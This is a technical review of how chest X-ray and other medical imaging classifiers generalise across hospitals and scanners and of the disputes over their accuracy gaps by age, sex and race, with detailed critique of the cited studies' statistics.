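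A network can use the texture as a shortcut when the disease is more common in images from one machine than another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found an example at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The portable machines on the wards came from Konica Minolta and those in the emergency department from Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours and distinctive printed text. A network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. Recognising the manufacturer would help a network predict pneumonia, because 41% of the ward X-rays had a positive pneumonia label, compared with 33% of the emergency ones. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

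Portable equipment is a clue to how ill a patient is, because staff use it for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Many of these patients have front-to-back X-rays, so the view is also a clue. The metal or printed markers that show left and right vary in style and position between hospitals. All of these differences can cause bias because the mix of patients varies between hospitals, departments and machines.

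### The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies

Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the NIH (ChestX-ray14), from Mount Sinai, and from both, and kept a third collection, from Indiana, for testing. Pneumonia labels were positive in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The Mount Sinai rate was higher partly because its labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

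The pooled network reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from its two training hospitals together. It scored 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. The combined figure is higher because it includes many pairs of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, which a network can rank correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by their hospital's prevalence, without looking at them, gave 0.861.

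To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia prevalence in training, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
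| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the two columns was significant for every unequal division and absent for the equal one. Gautam and colleagues later found the same mechanism with CheXpert and ChestX-ray14.

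The early COVID-19 networks whose positive and negative images came from separate sources were an extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites, plus the ChestX-ray14 images. The network lost half of its predictive performance on Spanish X-rays. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap did not close when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

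They then pasted the left-right marker from a COVID-19 X-ray into a negative one. This raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view on external images as well as on familiar ones. A classifier that relied on either feature could pass the external test if that feature was also correlated with the disease at the second hospital.

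How a dataset is put together seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked COVID-19 collections with networks that each respond to only one image property. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Four datasets and seven architectures

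Rafferty and Rajan, whose label audit appears above, also trained seven network architectures on each of the four large public collections and tested every network on all four. The networks predicted six labels: no finding, enlarged heart, lung cancer (in practice masses, nodules and lesions), pneumonia, pneumothorax and effusion. They used only PA views, in which the beam passes from back to front, to remove one known difference between hospitals. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven architectures, averaged over the labels.

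| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

The losses in AUPRC were larger. Networks trained on PadChest scored 0.72 to 0.82 on PadChest but 0.16 to 0.25 on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a loss of 0.53 to 0.65. Random guessing would score about 0.17, because the six findings have an average prevalence of roughly one in six.

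For each finding, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation images from the training collection and kept it for the other three collections, as a hospital would if it installed the software unchanged. For a ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the paper's text gives a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999, but the results table gives the reverse. The table must be right, because both give an F1 of 0.286, and a network with a sensitivity of 0.001 can't have an F1 above about 0.002. In the rest of the table, too, external sensitivity is at least 0.85, and specificity is at most 0.44 and often close to zero. The networks were reporting most findings in most patients, and since "no finding" was on the list, many X-rays must have been labeled both normal and diseased.

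Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to miscalibration, which is only part of the problem. Where the AUROC is near 0.5, new thresholds would only exchange false alarms for missed disease. The F1 scores they report on familiar images also look too high. On CheXpert, ResNet50 has a sensitivity of 0.838, a specificity of 0.786 and an F1 of 0.846, which together would require a prevalence of around 60%. The fall in F1 is therefore probably exaggerated, and the AUROC and AUPRC results are the better guide.

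Rafferty and Rajan's AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 are unusually low. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) also trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, and its AUROC fell only from 0.764 to 0.742. The two studies classified different findings and selected their images differently, and Sutariya and Petersen also kept front-to-back views. Still, one network moved from Boston to Stanford with little loss, so the change of hospital alone can't explain why seven others failed.

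The spread between architectures is another reason for caution. Of the networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet50 scored 0.59 and ResNet101, a deeper version of the same design, scored 0.88. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the architecture. The results for networks trained on PadChest and tested on ChestX-ray14 fit that conclusion, since all of them scored between 0.81 and 0.83, but the CheXpert-to-PadChest results do not. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, with a single random seed, so some of the spread may be due to chance, and it would take several runs per network to show how much.

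The researchers also filtered the data heavily. They removed many images from the common classes before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test sets no longer reflect any hospital's patients. PadChest was left with 48 pneumothorax images, of which about five would be in the test set, yet pneumothorax counts for a sixth of every average. Some networks trained on CheXpert scored higher on PadChest than on CheXpert, which suggests that the filtered PadChest images were easier to classify. The study also left out front-to-back views, which excluded most bedridden patients, for whom differences in equipment may matter most.

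In a separate test, Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to name the collection an image came from. It was right for at least 99.9% of the images from three of the collections and 90% of those from CheXpert. So the collections look very different, which may well confuse a classifier that has seen only one of them. Rafferty and Rajan also take this as a sign that classifiers may exploit these differences, but a classifier trained on a single collection gains nothing by recognising it, because all of its training images come from there. Shortcuts within a hospital, like the two departments at Mount Sinai, could also have contributed to the losses.

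The last part of the study tested each network on its own collection and compared patients by age and sex. It left out MIMIC-CXR because the researchers had no age or sex data for that collection.

| Patients | CheXpert: share, AUROC | ChestX-ray14: share, AUROC | PadChest: share, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34%, 0.80 | 45%, 0.90 | 53%, 0.91 |
| Men | 66%, 0.85 | 55%, 0.93 | 47%, 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 19%, 0.60 | 32%, 0.85 | 6%, 0.68 |
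| 40 to 64 | 49%, 0.88 | 56%, 0.94 | 31%, 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 32%, 0.75 | 12%, 0.61 | 63%, 0.82 |

Rafferty and Rajan attribute the weaker results to under-representation. That cannot explain the weaker PadChest results for women and for patients over 65, because each group is a majority in that dataset. Some of the groups are also very small. The PadChest test set would contain only about 130 patients under 40, and few of them can have had any of the rarer findings.

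### Scanner settings and image reconstruction

Patients, labels and scanners all differ between hospitals, so Dong and colleagues warn against attributing the gap between the two test sources in their 2026 competition to the hospital alone. To measure the effect of the scanner, researchers have to keep the patients and labels the same.

One way to separate the effects of scanners from differences in labelling is to choose a task whose labels are not in doubt. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* had networks predict age groups from mammograms, because hospitals record age exactly and don't differ in how they judge it. Another way is to process the same scan twice. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) did this with chest CT, using the same nodule detector throughout. Changing the reconstruction kernel, the filter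 that makes a CT image smoother or sharper, made the measured size of nodules unstable, while adding noise weakened detection. The technical data stored with each scan revealed neither problem, so a hospital can't rely on that data to identify risky scans.

For ordinary X-rays, the evidence comes from comparing machines and departments. *Benchmarking bias* (Heming, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) reports a 23% difference in sensitivity and specificity between images from a GE machine and a Varian machine. Four models tested in the same study had lower sensitivity but higher specificity in emergency patients, and the reverse in inpatients. When one measure rises as the other falls, the threshold is the more likely cause, and separate thresholds for each department might help. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of the machine from that of its patients. The paper also notes that the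 models did worse when an X-ray showed only one abnormality, so their results could look better in a department with sicker patients for that reason alone.

Reconstruction networks can clean up noisy scans before a classifier receives them, which lets hospitals use less radiation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested how these networks affect a classifier for 12 CheXpert findings. They added noise to mimic low-dose X-rays, restored the images with three kinds of network, and compared the classifier's output on the restored and original images. Average AUROC changed by about 1%. It fell slightly more for findings that were already hard to detect, such as lung lesions, where it dropped from 0.79 to 0.77.

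The effect on patient groups was less even. Wohlrapp and colleagues measured the largest difference between groups in sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Across 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction method, the gap between the sexes widened significantly in eight and narrowed significantly in none. The gap by age widened in four and narrowed in eight. No change by race was significant, but some racial groups were small and the margins of error wide. Chance would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so the shift by sex is probably real. It was usually small compared with the gaps the classifier already had on the original images. The largest shifts were around five percentage points. Retraining the reconstruction networks to treat groups more equally had little effect.

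Camera settings can also help a network recognise a patient's race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that reducing the influence of these settings reduced bias in underdiagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite the same work as evidence that the view is a major contributor.

### Pooled data and harmonised images

The obvious remedy is to train on images from several hospitals, and Zech and colleagues' results weakly support it. In Indiana, their pooled network scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 for the network trained only on NIH images and 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai images. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and the pooled network had more training images. The pooled network's score did fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but this isn't evidence against pooling, since the other two networks scored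 lower there. Pooling can still harm some patients, as Compton and colleagues found, and it looks safest where the hospitals have similar prevalences.

There is less evidence for making the images look alike. Sutariya and Petersen trained classifiers for 11 findings on MIMIC-CXR with three kinds of processing, five times each, and tested them on CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.742 with no extra processing, 0.738 with either local contrast evened out or the images cropped to a box around the lungs, and 0.696 with everything outside the lungs blacked out. Cropping made race somewhat harder to recognise in the CheXpert images, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it for that reason. Their basic network already used several good practices, such as randomly rotating and flipping the training images, so processing might help a less carefully trained network more.

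### Recalibration and retraining on local cases

Recalibration has better evidence, at least for single diseases. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for breast screening that needs no local diagnoses. It compares the distributions of scores on the old and new scanners. If the top 10% of mammograms score above 0.6 on the old scanner and above 0.3 on the new one, it converts a score of 0.3 on the new scanner to 0.6, and it converts all other scores in the same way. Like the prevalence correction, this leaves AUROC unchanged.

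Researchers tested a correction method on three scanners that the network had not been trained on, and measured Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The method raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651 on an IMS Giotto scanner. The index stayed at about 0.60 on a Siemens scanner and 0.64 on a GE scanner, although the method restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. It needed about 250 local cases. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, a company that develops mammography software.

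The method assumes that disease is equally common at both sites. If 10% of patients are ill at the old site and 20% at the new one, a threshold that flags 10% of patients at the old site will still flag only 10% at the new one, so even a perfect classifier would miss half of the ill patients. The assumption is a reasonable risk in national screening programmes, where prevalence is known and fairly stable. For a multi-label chest X-ray classifier, it would have to hold for every finding separately, and the prevalence of pneumonia alone varies several-fold between the public collections.

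A modest number of labelled local images avoids this problem. *CalibCause* (2026) tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease on images from a source left out of its training. Agreement with the local graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.524, compared with 0.746 for a network trained on that source. Refitting the four cut-points between grades on 200 labelled local images raised agreement to 0.597, closing about a third of the gap. The same refitting on images from the training sources added only 0.011, so part of the loss came from where the local graders set the boundaries between grades. The rest could come from how the images look or from having fewer training images.

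*GreenRFM* (2026) tested what further retraining can add by refitting progressively more of an abdominal CT model on data from a new hospital.

| What they refitted at the new hospital | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.705 |
| Layers that rescale the image features | 0.714 |
| Final linear classifier | 0.768 |
| Both of these | 0.786 |
| Whole network, starting from the original model | 0.821 |
| New network, trained only on local data | 0.804 |

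The first step, which mainly corrects for scanners and protocols, helped little, so the researchers infer that prevalence, diagnostic thresholds and the meaning of labels matter more than the machines. Prevalence is a doubtful explanation, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC. Differences in what local radiologists call positive are a better one. If so, the retrained model has partly learned to reproduce their judgments, which is useful only if they are right.

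### Acceptance tests before and after installation

Hospitals can run an acceptance test on their own machines to find such problems before they affect patients. The physicist determines how the equipment affects the image. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides scans of the same artificial body from 13 scanners at eight institutions. Because the body is always the same, any difference in a classifier's output must come from the scanning. For X-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that standardises images and flags those a person should review.

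Radiologists need to supply reliable labels, which takes a lot of work when a finding is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points takes 100 patients with the finding. At a prevalence of 1.2%, a hospital would have to collect about 8,300 consecutive X-rays to find that many. A more practical method is to search the archive for confirmed cases, measure sensitivity and specificity on those and a set of healthy patients, and then calculate the expected false alarms at the local prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* lists performance assessment, recalibration and the choice of decision rule as steps that a change in prevalence can disrupt.

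Heming and colleagues want developers to publish results for each device and department, which would help a hospital decide where to look first. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend local validation and regular audits. Neither team measured whether hospitals that do these things make fewer diagnostic errors, so the argument for acceptance testing is based on the failures it could catch.

Testing needs to continue after installation because manufacturers update their software. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated an update that sharpened the images from a single scanner, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. Their method, refitted each week on the previous two weeks of scans, soon restored it. They suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can check whether the scanner or the patient population has changed.

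## Comparisons of accuracy across patient groups

An acceptance test usually gives one sensitivity and one specificity per finding, and these averages can hide large differences between patients. To find them, researchers train a classifier or take an existing one, fix a threshold, group the test images by the patients' age, sex, race or insurance, and compare error rates between the groups. Almost every study of this kind finds gaps, but researchers disagree about what the gaps mean.

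### "No finding" as a measure of missed disease

Most chest X-ray classifiers have a "no finding" output, where a positive result means that the patient looks healthy. A false positive on this output is therefore an ill patient whom the classifier labels healthy.

| | Classifier answers "no finding" | Classifier does not |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ill patients | 120 | 680 |
| 200 healthy patients | 150 | 50 |

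A positive result here means that the patient is called healthy, so the false-positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate, 120 out of 800 ill patients, or 15%. The false-negative rate is the overdiagnosis rate, 50 out of 200 healthy patients, or 25%. The false discovery rate is the share of patients called healthy who are ill, 120 out of 270, or 44%.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, focused on underdiagnosis because hospitals may use such software for triage. A sick patient whom the software labels healthy goes to the back of the queue, whereas a patient given the wrong disease label still sees a doctor, who can correct it. The measure leaves out some missed diseases, such as a tumour that the classifier overlooks in a patient whose effusion it reports.

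### Gaps by age, sex, race and insurance

In *CheXclusion*, an earlier study of individual diseases, the same group (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained multi-label networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of the three. For each label they chose the threshold with the highest F1 and compared sensitivity between groups. The table gives the difference in sensitivity between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, averaged over the labels.

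| Groups compared | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 7.2 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 |
| Five age groups | 24.5 | 27.0 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Six racial and ethnic groups | 22.6 | no data | no data | no data |
| Three types of insurance | 10.0 | no data | no data | no data |

In MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was lower for women than for men on 10 of the 13 disease labels. It was below the median of the groups on 9 labels for Hispanic patients and on 10 for patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe women as the less favoured sex in every dataset, but outside MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was lower for women on only slightly more than half of the labels (7 of 13, 8 of 14 and 4 of 7).

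The rows of the table are hard to compare. Chance alone tends to produce a larger gap between the best and worst of six groups than between two groups, about 2.2 times as large if the groups are the same size and don't really differ. Some of the groups were also tiny. Native Americans make up 0.29% of the MIMIC-CXR images with recorded race, so the test set would contain about 80 of their images, perhaps five with a pneumonia label. Pneumonia had the largest racial gap, at 44 points, but in a group with five cases, one case changes the sensitivity by 20 points.

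The combined dataset had the smallest gaps by age and sex, and the researchers suggest that pooling sources reduces bias. That may be right, but the combined network predicted only the eight labels shared by all three collections, which leaves out difficult ones such as fractures and lung lesions. It was also tested on more patients per group, which by itself reduces gaps due to chance.

They also tested whether sensitivity was lower for a group when it accounted for fewer of a disease's cases. Only 6 of 33 correlations were significant after correction for the number of tests, and they concluded that adding more patients from a group might not close its gap. However, most of the correlations were positive, and each used at most 14 labels. With so few data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.76 to be significant after the correction, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

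The 2021 study examined the "no finding" label, using a combined set of 707,626 images. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid. It was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

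CheXpert and the combined set also showed more underdiagnosis in women and younger patients, but ChestX-ray14 showed more in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and that only 37 of the ChestX-ray14 test images from patients over 80 have the "no finding" label. The underdiagnosis rate is calculated from images of ill patients, and the dataset's age distribution suggests that fewer than 30 of those come from patients over 80.

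Both studies give confidence intervals from five networks that differ only in their random starting point. Each study tested all five on the same patients, so the intervals reflect how much the result varies between training runs but not how much it would vary with other patients, which is the larger uncertainty for a small group.

### The dispute over causes

In the 2021 study, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. A classifier that was generally worse for some patients would make more errors of both kinds, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took the pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. They suspected that the networks had learned, and perhaps amplified, doctors' tendency to overlook disease in these groups.

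Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the study could not show this. They objected that biased test labels can hide an unfair classifier. They also argued that if the test labels are good enough to expose a bias, so are the training labels, because both come from the same random split, and the network could not have learned the bias from them. This counts against wrong labels as the cause, but a network can also treat groups differently because it was trained on few images of one group or relies on a shortcut such as chest drains.

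Their other main point was prevalence. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40. A rough calculation shows how much this alone can do. Suppose that all labels are correct, that the image reveals the patient's age group, and that the evidence of disease is normally distributed and equally good in both groups (an AUROC of 0.87). An ideal classifier starts from each group's prevalence, as in the earlier example with findings A and B. With a threshold of 0.3 for everyone, it would make these errors:

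| | Over 40 | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of "no finding" | 9% | 21% |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 4% | 14% |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 55% | 31% |
| Ill patients among those called healthy | 49% | 43% |

The younger women have more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis, the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed to selective underdiagnosis in their 2021 study. The last row also matches that study, in which a "no finding" answer was more often right for younger patients and for women. The researchers explained that result by prevalence. Prevalence can therefore produce the whole pattern without any error in the labels, though the calculation doesn't show that it did.

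A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), criticised the study for leaving out confounders, which are characteristics that differ between the groups and also affect the error rate. Age is an obvious one, because Black patients in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are on average several years younger than white patients. The mix of diseases is another, because the underdiagnosed patients in the 2021 study had more lung lesions and fewer effusions than other ill patients. A group with more lesions would therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the classifier treated everyone alike. Selection also matters, because MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance only for patients who were admitted to intensive care.

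The original authors answered both letters in the same journal. Their 2021 paper had already argued that hospitals should want equal underdiagnosis rates even when prevalence differs, because a patient whose disease is missed is harmed whatever the reason. In the calculation above, an ill woman under 40 is three times as likely to be called healthy as one over 40, and she waits longer for a doctor even though the difference has an innocent explanation.

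Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences may be equally bad whatever the cause, but they insist on finding it because separate thresholds for each group can correct for differences in prevalence but not for biased labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds because those set on small groups are unreliable, each added attribute multiplies the number needed, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. Using separate thresholds to equalise underdiagnosis can also create a large gap in overdiagnosis between groups.

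The 2021 study established that a single threshold produced unequal error rates, measured against the labels in these collections, but not that the networks had learned doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues show in their letter that other explanations are plausible, though they say explicitly that they do not consider the networks fair. Neither group of researchers had correct labels for these patients. The later audit of MIMIC-CXR reports doesn't supply the labels needed, because it checked only images labelled "no finding", while the underdiagnosis rate depends on images without that label.

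### What resampling the test set changed

Glocker and colleagues tested the prevalence explanation in 2023 on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They set one threshold so that the network called 20% of all ill patients healthy, and another so that it falsely flagged effusion in 20% of patients without it. Without changing the network, they then resampled the test sets, repeating some images and dropping others, until the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence.

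| Error rate, original → resampled test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ill patients called healthy | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, ill patients called healthy | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| CheXpert, effusions missed | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusions missed | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |

After resampling, the racial gap in underdiagnosis disappeared in CheXpert and almost disappeared in MIMIC-CXR, which is good evidence that differences in age and prevalence caused most of it. Because resampling matches the groups on their recorded labels, the result is not evidence that those labels are right. A hospital's actual patients are not resampled, so at this threshold the MIMIC-CXR network would still miss a larger share of ill Black patients than of ill white patients.

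The gap for effusion hardly changed. In MIMIC-CXR, the network distinguished patients with effusion from those without it at least as well among Black patients as among white patients (an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.89). But it gave Black patients lower scores, so a single threshold missed more of their effusions and also produced fewer false positives. In CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues conclude that the network is actually worse at detecting effusions in Black patients, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the original test set, the AUROC was 0.86 for both groups, and a difference of 0.02 appeared only after resampling. The narrow confidence intervals around the resampled figures are also misleading, because repeating the images of a small group adds no new patients.

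The researchers also tested each network on the other's collection. The gaps stayed almost the same, which suggests that they come from the makeup of the test sets. But the networks could also share a bias, because both had learned from labels made by similar software at American hospitals, and Black patients were younger and had fewer effusions in both collections.

### Vision-language models compared with radiologists

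Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with reports and don't need a list of labels, so in principle they could avoid some labelling errors. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for effusion, lung opacity and a widened central chest. But the differences in missed findings between men and women, old and young, and Black and white patients were larger for the model than for the average of the radiologists. Yang and colleagues report a similar result on Vietnamese images.

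This comparison is valuable because the radiologists and the model read the same images, so a difficult mix of patients affects both. But the comparison by race includes few Black patients. If the 666 images have the same racial makeup as the rest of CheXpert, about 36 are of Black patients, and only some of those show any given finding. The paper still reports p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably because it treats 1,000 random resamplings of the same patients as 1,000 separate observations. In that case, running more resamplings would lower the p-values further. Averaging across three radiologists also smooths out some of their individual errors, while the result for the single model has no such averaging.

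The largest comparison tested CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR. Among women, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance cannot explain the gap. Differences in prevalence might explain much of it, since the researchers found significant differences between the groups and used the same threshold for all of them. The group sizes match those of the full MIMIC-CXR collection, which supplied CheXzero's training images, so the test probably included images the model had already seen.

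Learning without labels did not clearly narrow or widen the gaps between patient groups. CheXzero, which learns this way, had smaller gaps than an ordinary classifier of similar accuracy on MIMIC-CXR, but generally larger ones on the other four collections.

Yang and colleagues then checked 48 findings in PadChest, each with more than 100 cases. The gap between men and women exceeded five points for 31 of them. However, for a finding with 50 male and 50 female cases and a sensitivity of about 70%, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, more than half the time. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which had 102 cases. The paper reports a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0, but a realistic margin for so few cases would be well over ten points either way.

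Gaps between age groups were much larger, above 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, and too consistent to be due to chance. The largest was 100 points, for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, which means the model detected every tube in one age group and none in the other. A gap this extreme is more likely when a group has very few cases.

### Whether classifiers use a patient's race

One suspected cause of racial gaps in accuracy is that the classifier detects a patient's race, which then influences its diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can identify self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. They also found that race could be predicted from the encoder outputs of a network trained only to detect disease. Researchers usually test for this by freezing the encoder and training a new final layer to predict race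 from its output.

Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on encoders that could not have learned anything about race in X-rays.

| Encoder | AUROC for recognising Black patients in CheXpert |
|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, white patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted as well from the output of an encoder trained without medical images as from that of one trained on chest X-rays. So a successful prediction shows that the image contains information about race and that the encoder retains it, but not that the disease classifier uses it.

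To test this more directly, the team trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. It was much better at recognising race (average AUROC was 0.17 higher) but no better at detecting disease. In its encoder output, the directions that best separated racial groups differed from the one that separated ill from healthy patients. In the ordinary disease network, neither race nor sex visibly aligned with disease, though age did. In statistical tests, however, effusion scores were still distributed differently for Black patients. The researchers conclude that they have no strong evidence that the networks use race, but that they could have missed weak effects.

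This makes one of Yang and colleagues' arguments less convincing. They trained a final layer on CheXzero's output for 480 MIMIC-CXR images and recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did barely better than guessing. They suggest that this encoding of race could explain the underdiagnosis gaps. But Glocker and colleagues also got 0.78 from the encoder trained on everyday photographs, though on a different collection, and Yang and colleagues included no such control.

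More elaborate detection methods can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected 13 methods that search encoder outputs for traces of a patient's group. Three of them raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no group differences. On MIMIC-CXR, 5 of the 13 methods detected race, but excluding those three, only 2 of the remaining 10 did.

Even that count may be too high. Another method, which analyses frequencies, always raised a false alarm on outputs of 512 numbers, the largest size tested, and at least one of the encoders produces outputs of 768. Cajas and colleagues list it among the methods that most often raised an alarm on the X-ray data. They also report that age and race triggered exactly the same methods for every encoder, and acknowledge that fixed cut-offs can hide real differences between the two attributes.

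The simplest method, a linear classifier, detected sex but not race. The researchers take this to mean that networks encode race in a more complicated form. But a strict cut-off or the small samples of 1,500 to 2,000 images could also explain the result, since Glocker and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both recovered race with a single linear layer.

### Thresholds, small groups and many comparisons

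The size of a gap depends on the threshold, and these studies chose theirs in different ways. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maximised F1, Glocker and colleagues fixed the overall false-positive rate at 20%, and Yang and colleagues maximised Youden's index. The effect is easy to see in the calculation for women over and under 40, where only the threshold changes:

| Threshold for "no finding" | Underdiagnosis, over 40 | Underdiagnosis, under 40 | Difference | Ratio |
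|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 40% | 21 points | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 14% | 9 points | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 4.2 |

The same classifier has a gap of 4 or 21 points for the same patients. Raising the threshold makes the difference smaller but the ratio larger, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how a study expresses it. For this reason, a team led by the radiologist Paul Yi wants researchers and software companies to report their thresholds, according to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*. The team doubts that one measure of fairness will ever suit every purpose. Mathematically, no imperfect classifier can have equal underdiagnosis, overdiagnosis and false discovery rates in two groups with different prevalence.

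A competition on COVID-19 severity shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared the best models of nine teams on X-rays from 814 patients. The models gave each X-ray one severity score from 0 to 24, so they were not multi-label classifiers, but the statistical problems are the same. The researchers compared each of 12 patient groups with the largest group of its kind, using three criteria. These were a significant difference in agreement with the radiologists' scores, a difference of more than ten points in sensitivity for moderate or severe disease, and the average of the differences in sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

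The winning model had no disadvantaged groups by the first criterion but three by each of the others. The runner-up had one by the first and none by the others. Either model could therefore be considered fairer, depending on the criterion.

The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that the study was exploratory. Nine models and 12 groups give 108 tests of agreement. About five would be significant by chance, and 15 were, so some of the differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which. The most consistent result is that eight of the nine models agreed less well with radiologists for patients aged 75 to 84, 85 and over, or both. All nine were tested on the same patients, though, so an unusual set of elderly patients would have affected every model.

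Only 33 patients were 85 or older. If about a third of them had moderate or severe disease, as in the whole test set, sensitivity for this group was calculated from about 11 patients. One more missed case would lower it by about nine percentage points, and the threshold for calling a model biased was ten.

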